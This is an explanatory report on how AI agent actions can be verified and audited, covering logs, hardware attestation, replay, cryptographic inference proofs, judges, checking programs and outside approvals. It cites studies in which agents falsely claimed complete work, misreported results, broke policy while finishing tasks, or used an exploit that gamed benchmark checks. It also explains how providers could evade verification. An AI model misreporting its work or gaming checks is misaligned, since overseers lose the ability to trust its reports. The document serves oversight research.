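Under the rule for ordinary crash recorders, published on EUR-Lex, the recorded data leave out the vehicle's identity, its location, the driver, and the date and time. Images are harder to keep anonymous because they can show pedestrians' faces and other cars' license plates. Parts suppliers object more to the cost than to the privacy risk. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that requiring unnecessary data would raise cloud storage bills and complicate vehicle design. This objection is stronger against continuous recording than against 14 seconds of images per event, though the total cost also depends on how often events trigger the recorder.

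Storage costs little for software agents. Rhodes and Kang's compressed log takes about 1.1 kilobytes for a run with eight events, so 10,000 runs a day for 30 days take about 330 megabytes. The documents and tool responses needed for replay could add ten to a hundred times as much, or roughly 3 to 33 gigabytes. But by storing them, a company would keep a copy of much of what its agent read, including customers' personal data.

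Sharif's solution is to log only fingerprints of the inputs and outputs. This protects privacy but makes it harder to check whether an action followed policy. An auditor can't tell from a fingerprint alone whether the disputed email contained customer data or whether a payment was for $200 or $400. To find out, the auditor has to get the original from somewhere else and confirm that its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

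Fingerprints also protect short, predictable data poorly. Someone who knows every other detail of a payment to the plumber could find the amount by calculating the fingerprint for each whole-dollar amount up to $500 and seeing which one matches. The draft's statement that nobody can reverse its content fingerprint to recover the original is therefore wrong for this kind of data. Adding a secret random number to the data before calculating the fingerprint prevents this, but the auditor must be able to get the number when necessary.

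Deleting personal data creates another problem, because removing a record breaks the chain. Sharif replaces the record with a "tombstone" that contains the reason for the deletion and the original fingerprint, so the chain stays intact. But a company could also replace the record of the $400 payment with a tombstone that cites a fake privacy request, and the chain would still pass. The auditor would see that a record was gone but not what it had contained. A log that allows deletions therefore needs a separate check that someone really made each deletion request.

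A company can also delete data because the required retention period has ended. If it erases the disputed email after six months and the recipient complains in the seventh, it can use the fingerprint to confirm the recipient's copy, but the customer records the agent read may be gone.

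## Proving which system produced an action

An unaltered log can still record the wrong system. Suppose a company's payment assistant passes its test by making 29,956 correct payments in a row. The company then switches to a cheaper language model without telling anyone. The log still shows the old model's name because the company's own software fills in that field. The test results no longer apply, but an auditor cannot tell that from the log.

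A signature on the log doesn't solve the problem, because the company holds the signing key. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to signed receipts in general because they come from the party that might be cheating.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. Honest mistakes can also go unnoticed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before the company found it. It also cites tests in which some companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2 scored only 61 to 72 percent for similarity to a reference version in how the model called tools.

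An auditor needs evidence about the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and about its configuration, which includes its hidden instructions, tools and settings. The evidence has to cover the action in question, because a provider could run the approved model only while an auditor is watching. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this "fairwashing" when ordinary users get a biased model instead.

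### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run software in a protected area whose memory the computer's owner cannot read or change. Attestation uses such a processor as a witness:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the assistant's software starts in the protected area, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, called a measurement.
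3. The software creates a signing key of its own, which never leaves the protected area.
4. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurement and the software's public key.
5. The assistant signs each payment with its own key. An auditor checks that signature, the processor's signature, and whether the measurement matches the approved software.

The company can't sign a payment from a different program, because it has no access to the key. If it changes the approved program, the measurement changes. But the measurement covers only what the processor measured. If the assistant downloads its instructions from a web page after it starts, someone can change the page without affecting the measurement.

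Attestation adds little delay. Grigor and colleagues estimate that a model takes at most about 1.3 times as long to run in protected hardware, and recent processors can handle large models. However, anyone relying on attestation must also trust the chip's manufacturer, its firmware and its resistance to physical attack. Researchers have extracted secret keys from such chips. Song adds that attestation limits a provider to particular processors, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

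### The TRACE standard

Attestation evidence differs between manufacturers, so an auditor needs a common format. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on August 25 that it would host one, called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). The security company OPAQUE contributed the standard after developing it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The project's page, *TRACE v0.1*, gives an example record for an agent that processes payments.

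| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and a fingerprint of the weights |
| Runtime | Type of processor and the measurement of the software |
| Policy | A fingerprint of the rules and whether the software enforced them |
| Tool transcript | The number of tool calls, here three, and a fingerprint of the transcript |
| Appraisal | An outside verifier's verdict on the evidence |

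The model in the example is one of Anthropic's. If the agent calls that model over the internet, the agent's processor cannot measure the weights, which are on Anthropic's servers, so anyone checking the record has to trust Anthropic that the fingerprint is correct. If a company runs an open-weight model in its own protected hardware, the processor can measure the weights directly. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports a related point from OPAQUE, that having the weights does not prove that the approved model ran unmodified.

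OPAQUE's chief executive also told reporters that TRACE makes it possible to prove what agents "actually did". That holds only for tool calls that pass through the measured software, and an auditor still needs the transcript to see how much the agent paid and to whom. The standard is at version 0.1, a draft that may change in incompatible ways. Its software had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems can download the same package repeatedly, so that figure doesn't show how many companies use it.

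### Replay and rounding

A verifier with a copy of the model doesn't need special hardware, because it can rerun the model on the recorded input and compare the results. But a rerun often gives a different output even when the same model produced the original. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B was run 1,000 times on one input and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always took the most likely next token.

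The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does the next sum. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. That order depends on the type of processor, the software, and how many other customers' requests the server is handling. In models that send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, the other requests can also affect which subnetworks the server uses.

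These differences are usually tiny. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

DiFR's main method avoids this by checking each token separately. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, and a number called the seed determines the random part. The provider and the verifier use the same seed. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's complete answer through the model in one pass, and calculates for every possible token i at each position

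sᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, gᵢ is the random noise that the seed produces, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the noise matters. The model should pick the token with the highest total. The verifier records how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest.

Suppose that at one position the verifier calculates 5.30 for "paid" and 5.29 for "sent", and the provider's answer has "sent". The gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the answer has "kept", with a total of 2.30, the gap is 3.00, which rounding can't plausibly explain. In either case the verifier continues to the next position using the provider's text, so one difference doesn't cause others.

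With the same seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the average gap could reveal a provider that was not running the model as specified. They measured detection by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When the provider stored the weights with only 4 bits each to save money, the method reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting reduced precision in the model's working memory was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the verifier had to allow for several types of hardware that an honest provider might use.

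These results concern batches of output, and a payment instruction might be only 50 tokens long. Even a misconfigured model often produces more than 95 percent of the same tokens as the approved one, so a short output may not be enough to tell them apart. An exact match is still useful to someone auditing one payment, because it shows that the approved model would have made the same payment with that seed, whichever model ran. The seed must be fixed beforehand, or the provider could try seeds until the approved model produced the payment the provider wanted.

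A second version of DiFR compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and detects 4-bit weights from just two tokens. It cannot show that the model chose those tokens, because a provider could write any payment instruction, run the approved model over the text, and submit valid internal values.

Both versions require the weights, so outsiders can use either one only on open-weight models. The main version also requires the seed, unless the verifier asks for answers at temperature zero, where there is no randomness. A provider could cheat on such spot checks by using the approved model only for temperature-zero requests.

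### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs can, in principle, let outsiders check a model whose weights are secret. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that some weights matching the commitment turn this input into this output. Gabbay's payment certificates have the same logical form, but a language model performs billions of calculations for every token. According to Anchuri and colleagues, a full proof adds computationally intensive cryptographic operations to every elementary step, and typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computing as the computation itself.

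Karvonen and colleagues report that ZKTorch took about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove one token from a model with 7 billion parameters, and that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion, plus 986 seconds to prepare commitments. Full proofs now require less computation. According to Song, the most efficient system takes, per processor, 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary eight-processor server needs to read the prompt.

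Several designs from 2026 save time by proving only a sample of the model's computation. The provider commits to the model's intermediate results before it learns which ones the verifier will check, so it can't prepare only those.

| Design | Model | Time to prove | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---:|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | Every step |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama 2, 70 billion | 1,259 seconds | 5 of 163 chunks |
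| *TensorCommitments* | Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.1 seconds | Sampled values in selected layers |
| *FlashProve-Next* | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | Sampled blocks and tokens |

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the model's computation into chunks. The provider commits to the values that pass between chunks, then proves the first and last chunks and three others chosen at random. A verifier without the weights checked the proof for a 70-billion-parameter model in 46 seconds. But the proof system requires whole-number arithmetic, and running the model that way took another 13.5 hours for at most eight tokens of text.

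The chance of catching a provider depends on how much it falsifies. If half of the 161 chunks between the ends are false, a random sample of three includes at least one false chunk 87.5 percent of the time. If only one is false, the chance is 3 in 161, or 1.9 percent, and it takes 37 independent audits of the same fault to raise that to 50 percent. An outsider has to supply the random choice. Lim and Yong showed on a small model that a provider that derives the sample from its own commitment can keep altering the commitment, at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt, until the sample misses the false chunks.

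The whole-number model may also differ from the one the provider advertises. In Lim and Yong's test on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the whole-number and original versions ranked the same next token highest only 85 percent of the time. Even a proof of every chunk would therefore not show that the original model would have made a particular payment. Lim and Yong also do not claim that their prototype keeps the weights secret.

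*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower overhead. Proving added 0.97 percent to the time the model took to answer, and verification added 0.12 percent. The verifier mainly checks the layers that most affect the output, but it makes some choices at random so that a provider can't hide changes elsewhere. It detected 96 percent of the attacks in the tests. An attacker who falsifies fewer values is more likely to escape detection, and Baser and colleagues state that the commitment checks alone do not establish where an answer came from.

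Anchuri and colleagues found that checking individual neurons at random works badly, because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers. Their verifier instead follows a random path from the output back to the input and checks every neuron on it. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the formal guarantee covers only the use of a substantially different model, and the opened values reveal some information about the approved model.

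Song's design keeps the weights and hidden instructions secret and lets the provider run its model normally. It checks whether sampled calculations are within the rounding error that hardware would produce in an honest run. At the default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. If that limit is lowered to 10 percent, a proof takes about 6.6 times as much computing.

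Those limits make sense for catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, because the substitution changes most of the computation. They are much less useful for checking a single payment. Changing one digit of an account number affects about one token, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the design's goals. Lim and Yong's proof ties the final chunk to the answer, but if a forger can find one false intermediate result that leads to a different account number, and runs the rest of the model correctly from there, the chance of detection is again 1.9 percent. An auditor who needs cryptographic evidence about every step behind one payment still needs a full proof.

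### Proofs of Autonomy

Many agents call a closed model over the internet. Their developers can prove what the provider's servers sent back, but they cannot attest to, replay or prove what happens on those servers. *Proofs of Autonomy* (Grigor, Schroeder de Witt and Martinovic, 2025) proposes giving each agent an unchangeable Agent Card that lists its configuration, its capabilities and the kinds of proof it accepts. Each action then comes with evidence that it followed from that configuration.

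The evidence is a Web Proof. The agent's host shares control of its end of an encrypted connection with an independent notary, and neither can complete the session alone. This prevents the host from inventing a reply that looks genuine, which it could do with an ordinary encrypted connection because both ends hold the same keys. Only the host can read the messages. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the host later reveals the parts an auditor needs while hiding passwords.

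On a cryptocurrency trading agent, this added less than 2 seconds per interaction after the initial setup. The follow-up paper, *VET Your Agent*, measured longer conversations. The first message took 15 to 80 percent longer than a direct call, and by the 32nd message each call took roughly two to seven times as long, because the agent resends the whole conversation every time.

A Web Proof shows that a named provider's server gave a particular reply to a particular request. It doesn't show that the provider ran the model it advertises, so the provider could switch to a cheaper model undetected. The auditor also has to trust the notary, since anyone with the notary's signing key could forge proofs.

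The host also keeps some control. Suppose it wants the trading agent to buy a certain token, and the model recommends this in one run out of ten. The host can repeat the request until it gets that answer, discard the other runs, and present a genuine proof. It could also reuse an old proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest using timestamps or public random numbers to prevent reuse. To detect the discarded runs, an auditor would need a record of every request.

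### The right model and the wrong payment

Suppose a thief alters the account number on a plumber's invoice, and the payment assistant sends $200 to the thief. The approved model ran with the approved instructions in protected hardware, so the attestation is valid. A replay produces the same payment. A full cryptographic proof of the computation and a proof that the payment is within the $500 daily cap both pass.

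The evidence does narrow the search for the cause by ruling out a substituted model, which leaves the invoice and the way the model handled it. Investigators can also replay the run with the plumber's real account number on the invoice and see whether the payment changes. But none of these checks would give them a reason to investigate. To discover the mistake, someone has to compare the account that received the money with the plumber's.

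## Judging a finished action from its results and records

Once a payment has gone through, a checker can compare it with what the user wanted. The verdict can come from the agent's own report, a judge that reads the trace, or a program that inspects the resulting state. The three verdicts would probably differ for the invoice that the thief altered.

| Source of the verdict | What it is based on | Likely verdict on the $200 payment |
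|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The assistant's final message, "I paid the plumber $200" | Correct |
| A judge | The invoice, the transfer and the bank's reply | Correct, because the money went to the account on the invoice |
| A program | The bank's ledger and the plumber's account number from an earlier payment | Wrong |

The program catches the error only because someone gave it the plumber's real account number. If it took the number from the invoice, it would pass the payment too.

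A simpler failure is false success, in which an agent reports that a task is done when it is not. For example, the assistant might tell the user that it paid the plumber even though the bank rejected the transfer.

### What agents report about their own work

Many users read only the agent's final report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, which isn't a fault in itself because a summary has to leave out routine steps. But the share was about the same whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent, so readers couldn't use it to predict which sessions would need correction.

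Omissions matter more when an agent was supposed to do everything on a list. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review every file in a collection, in five scenarios that included a security audit of a billing service and a review of mathematical proofs. The files were small enough for each model to process them all at once. A program counted a file as touched if any line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool output.

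Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of untouched files. In 52.8 percent of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: false claim of a complete review | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned |
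|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% |
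| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% |

Each model had 100 runs except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three scenarios involving code and had 40.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8 percent, but their users knew the review was incomplete. In a separate experiment with six of the models, agents covered more files when made to delegate parts of the review to other agents. When a review was still incomplete, however, the report was misleading 83 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

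These rates do not apply to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports. They also analyzed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and grouped these claims into eleven types under four categories. A claim can belong to more than one category.

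| Category | Share of claims | Types |
|---|---:|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Calling work complete when part is missing; promising behavior in conditions that the software does not handle; treating an intermediate result as proof that everything works |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities; wrong accounts of which actions took place; wrong results of checks |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Causes that the evidence does not establish; incorrect rules about how software behaves |
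| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Evidence credited to the wrong source, the wrong object or the wrong version |

Many of these claims came with real evidence. In one session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed a health check, but the check ran on an older version without the fix. A payment assistant would make the same mistake if it cited yesterday's $200 receipt as proof of today's payment.

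The breakdown covers only errors that a user noticed. Users find out quickly when a feature doesn't work, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody challenges.

Training may be part of the reason models give misleading reports. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. To reduce such claims, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models were released later, yet their reports were misleading in 93.6 percent of incomplete reviews. This figure doesn't show whether the training helped, because the study had no comparable models without it.

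### How well judges detect false success

After the agent has finished, a judge can read the whole trace without the time pressure of a runtime gate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether judges could then detect false success, in which an agent fails but claims to have succeeded. It used 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by agents from eight model families. The benchmark's own program marked 1,730 runs as failures, and in 616 of these the agent's final message claimed success. The proportion of failures that were false successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

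Advani measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On a sample of 295 runs, none scored above 0.65 with any prompt, including one that asked the judge to review the run turn by turn. Giving judges the full task specification did not help. The best score, 0.64, came from Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's final message. This fits Advani's explanation that confident closing language misleads judges.

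Much simpler programs did better. They learn from labeled examples which words and word pairs tend to accompany false success, then score a run by the ones it contains. On tasks not in the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Advani had labeled the runs partly by searching final messages for phrases such as "successfully", so the programs might just have learned to detect those phrases. But in an easier test, a version without the final message scored 0.924, close to the 0.934 of a version given only that message.

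The programs depend heavily on the vocabulary of a particular business. When trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. An agent could also learn to word its messages differently.

Two of Advani's other comparisons exaggerate the weakness of judges. In one, an operator reviews the 10 percent of runs rated most suspicious. The word-based program finds 72 percent of false successes this way, and the best judge finds only 13 percent. But false successes made up only about 7 percent of the runs in the program's test and nearly half in the judge's, so even a perfect judge could find at most about a fifth of them in a tenth of the runs. AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are, so it is fairer to compare the program's 0.83 with the judge's 0.64.

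In a test on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks such as payments and shopping, the best judge scored 0.54. The agent had failed in every run, and the runs differed only in whether it admitted the failure. A perfect judge asked whether the agent had completed the task would have answered no every time and scored about 0.5.

All five judge models date from 2025 or earlier, so the limit of 0.65 may not apply to current ones. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 2,356 claims from coding agents' reports and gave it access to the records of the work. When they asked only whether a report contained unfaithful claims, the model found 60 percent of them, and 79 percent of its flags were correct. When they had it check each claim against the records and look for known types of error, it found 87 percent, and 91 percent of its flags were correct.

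The task was different from Advani's, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The same team devised the procedure and labeled the claims, which may have increased the agreement between them. Still, the result suggests that newer judges can be useful if they have to compare each statement with evidence. Judges without such a procedure can accept too many claims. A language model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to match claims with logs accepted 37 of 63 claims that failed a manual check, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

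An auditor who has the model's weights can also examine the values it computes internally. In *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier trained on those values detected false completion reports somewhat better than the strongest judge, with an AUROC 0.086 higher on average. The researchers tested only three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

### What judges miss

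A judge's detection rate can be misleading without its false alarm rate on similar runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk to measure both. A script handled 100 requests correctly, and Mohammadi then made 300 faulty versions of these runs, each with one error, such as issuing a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. In 200 of the faulty versions, the final reply to the customer was identical to that in the correct run.

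One judge, based on the model Qwen2.5 14B, received only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the 200 faults, depending on their type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it received was the same in both cases. Any judge that receives only the request and the reply, including one based on a newer model, would be unable to tell these runs apart.

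The same model flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs when it saw every step and was told to check each one. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it lost about a third of this advantage, so the instructions mattered as well as the evidence.

Even the judge that checked each step missed most false statements in the reply. In each of 50 runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises or claims to the reply, such as that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge flagged the one about a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. It often discussed the reply and then approved it because the agent had followed the procedure.

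The perfect score on the 200 faults also depended on the kind of error. When Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 requests itself, a rule-based program found faults in 13 runs, all of which had ended too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13. A smaller judge, based on Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs in the main test, so its 99 percent detection rate had no practical value. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well check replies better, but they would still need to be tested on faulty runs and matching correct ones.

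### Programs that inspect the resulting state

A program can check an action by looking at what changed instead of relying on the agent's report. For the payment assistant, it would compare the bank's ledger before and after the transfer to test whether the specification's postcondition holds.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (*OpenComputer*, 2026) built programs for 33 desktop applications that check whether an agent has succeeded at a task. Each program reads the application's data directly, for instance from saved files or an internal database. Human reviewers decided whether an agent had succeeded on each of 120 tasks. The researchers then compared the reviewers' verdicts with those of the programs and of a judge. The judge read the agent's actions and chose which screenshots to examine.

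| Checker | Tasks on which it agreed with the human reviewers |
|---|---:|
| Program | 113 of 120 |
| Judge | 95 of 120 |

Many mistakes are hard to see in a screenshot. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. The spreadsheet would look nearly right, but a program that reads the cells can detect the error.

The choice of tasks also favored the programs, because Wei and colleagues had excluded 17 tasks with some part that a program could not reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the intended boxes. And the programs reached this level only after repairs. Before then, they agreed with the human reviewers 85 percent of the time, not far above the judge's 79 percent.

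A language model helped find the faults in the checking program. In 450 practice runs, its verdict differed from the program's in 159 cases, and errors in the program caused 76 of these. An automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76. A judge can therefore be useful as a second opinion even where a program gives the final verdict, because their disagreements show which verdicts to check for errors.

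If the state and the conversation disagree, the verdict should normally be based on the state. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took a successful run of a banking task, in which the agent has to verify a customer's identity and log the result, and removed the logging step. One checking program still passed the run because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation. Another correctly rejected it because the log entry was missing from the database.

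### Near-misses that checking programs accept

A checking program can also be wrong and certify a failure. Zhang and colleagues audited the official checking programs of several benchmarks. For 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, they made near-misses by removing one step from a correct solution or slightly changing one value, so a $200 payment might become $201. They also tested what happened if the agent did nothing.

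The programs worked properly on 89 of the tasks. On 33 others, they accepted at least one near-miss and caught only 53 percent of a task's near-misses on average. On the remaining 24 tasks, the correct solution does not change the database, so doing nothing passed the database comparison. Twenty-three of these tasks had no other check, so an agent that did nothing got full marks.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed faults |
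|---|---:|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near-miss, and on 24 more, doing nothing passes the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to a code change with one block missing |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 tasks get a different verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |

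MCP-Atlas uses a judge, while the other three use programs. In Agents' Last Exam, one program checked five totals but not which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". A checker for the payment assistant would have the same flaw if it confirmed that $200 had left the account but not who received it.

The researchers made these near-misses on purpose, and agents might rarely produce them. The figures therefore show that the checks have gaps, but not how often the checks give wrong verdicts in practice. The risk of wrong verdicts is greater if developers use the checks to train agents, because training rewards any action that passes.

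A checking program also has to run where the agent cannot alter it. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which an exploit scored 100 percent on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official checking program ran its tests in an environment that the agent could modify, and accepted the output.

These faults also cast some doubt on Advani's results, because Advani used τ²-bench's verdicts as the ground truth. All 24 tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing are airline tasks, and about 18 percent of Advani's runs were on airline tasks. If some of the runs counted as successes were really failures, a judge that correctly flagged them would have been marked wrong. Nobody has measured how many such runs there were, and Advani may have used an earlier version of the tasks.

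Language models can write checking programs, but these programs tend to reject correct work. Zhang and colleagues had the model GLM-5.2 write one for each task before any agent attempted it. Their system, Veritas, tells the model what evidence will be available and how to avoid common mistakes. The resulting programs agreed with official verdicts more often than those from seven other setups, but on a benchmark of command-line tasks they accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions. A payment service with such a checker would refuse to certify many correct payments.

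### Correct results reached by forbidden steps

Even a perfect check of the final state can pass an action that broke the rules. Suppose a shop requires its agent to confirm that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. If the agent skips this step and the customer happens to be eligible, the right person gets the right amount, and the database looks just as it would if the agent had followed the rule. A checker can find the violation only from a trace that includes the steps before the refund.

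In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), Cao, Driouich and Thomas measured how often agents complete a task but behave incorrectly along the way. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. They counted a completed task as a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, described the policy and the customer's data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

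| Model and tasks | Success by result alone | Success with correct procedure | Share of successes lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral-Large-3 lost its lead over Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks when procedure counted as well as the result. Measured consistency also fell. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58 percent of retail tasks when judged by result alone, but on only 24 percent when procedure also counted.

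Forbidden actions account for only part of the drop. Cao and colleagues examined the airline cases by hand and found that actions that broke policy made up 24 to 35 percent of the errors, depending on the model. Most of the other errors were wrong or unsupported statements to the customer, such as an invented rule or a miscalculated refund. An agent can issue a permitted refund and still describe the policy badly, so this measure is broader than the safe success rate used for gated agents.

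A judge based on GPT-5, which was also one of the models under test, gave the verdicts on procedure. The manual review upheld 94 to 95 percent of the judge's rejections of airline successes. It did not check the successes the judge had accepted for violations, so the true drop could be larger.

All three models date from 2025, and the size of the drop may be different for newer ones. The 11 frontier models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* lost a smaller share of their successes when unauthorized damage disqualified a run, although the tasks and the measure were also different. With newer models too, an evaluator who looks only at the final state can't detect a skipped check that didn't affect it.

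A program can detect some of these violations exactly by applying rules to the trace. Mohammadi's program used eight rules and caught every refund issued without an eligibility check. It missed every run in which the agent looked up an order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, because no rule covered that.

An added rule requiring the expected sequence of steps caught all of those runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by a real agent that the original eight rules had passed. In some of these, the agent may have skipped something important, while in others it may have only worked in a different order. The specification has to define which steps are compulsory. For the refund, it could require an eligibility check before the money moves and allow everything else in any order.

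## Approvals and audits by independent bodies

The company that runs an agent often chooses the rules, keeps the records and writes the checking program. Customers, regulators and insurers who don't want to take its word can rely on an outside body that has examined the system. How much they can trust the resulting certificate or report depends on who issued it and what evidence the issuer had.

| Approval or audit | Who issues it | Main evidence | What it permits |
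|---|---|---|---|
| UN approval of an automated driving system | A national approval authority | Audited safety management, a safety case and tests | Sale of that type of vehicle in participating countries |
| Aircraft type certificate | An aviation authority | Analysis, documents and tests of the design | Aircraft built to the design can qualify to fly |
| EU conformity assessment for high-risk AI | Often the system's own provider | Technical documents and quality management | Sale in the European Union |
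| AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents | A private company and its accredited auditors | An audit and attempts to make the agent misbehave | Nothing by law, but customers may ask for it |
| Review of an AI developer's risk report | An outside evaluator | The report and sometimes internal data | Nothing by law |

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted two matching sets of rules for autonomous vehicles. Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which a manufacturer applies to one national authority, the authority examines a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other participating countries accept the result. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has no approval procedure, so it also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Countries have to write it into national law before it is binding.

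Regulation 185 should take effect in January 2027 unless too many countries object. Under the treaty terms quoted in the United Nations notice, a country can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it. China has gone ahead with its own mandatory standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types a year later. China's delegate said the rules were based on the draft global regulation, with more detailed provisions added.

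A manufacturer has to supply four kinds of evidence:

- **Safety management:** Auditors examine how the company finds hazards, approves releases and responds to incidents throughout the system's life.
- **A safety case:** The company argues that the system poses no unreasonable risk and supports each step with evidence.
- **Tests:** The company tests the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and shows that its simulators are realistic enough to trust.
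- **Monitoring in service:** After the vehicles go on sale, the company keeps measuring how they perform and reports the results.

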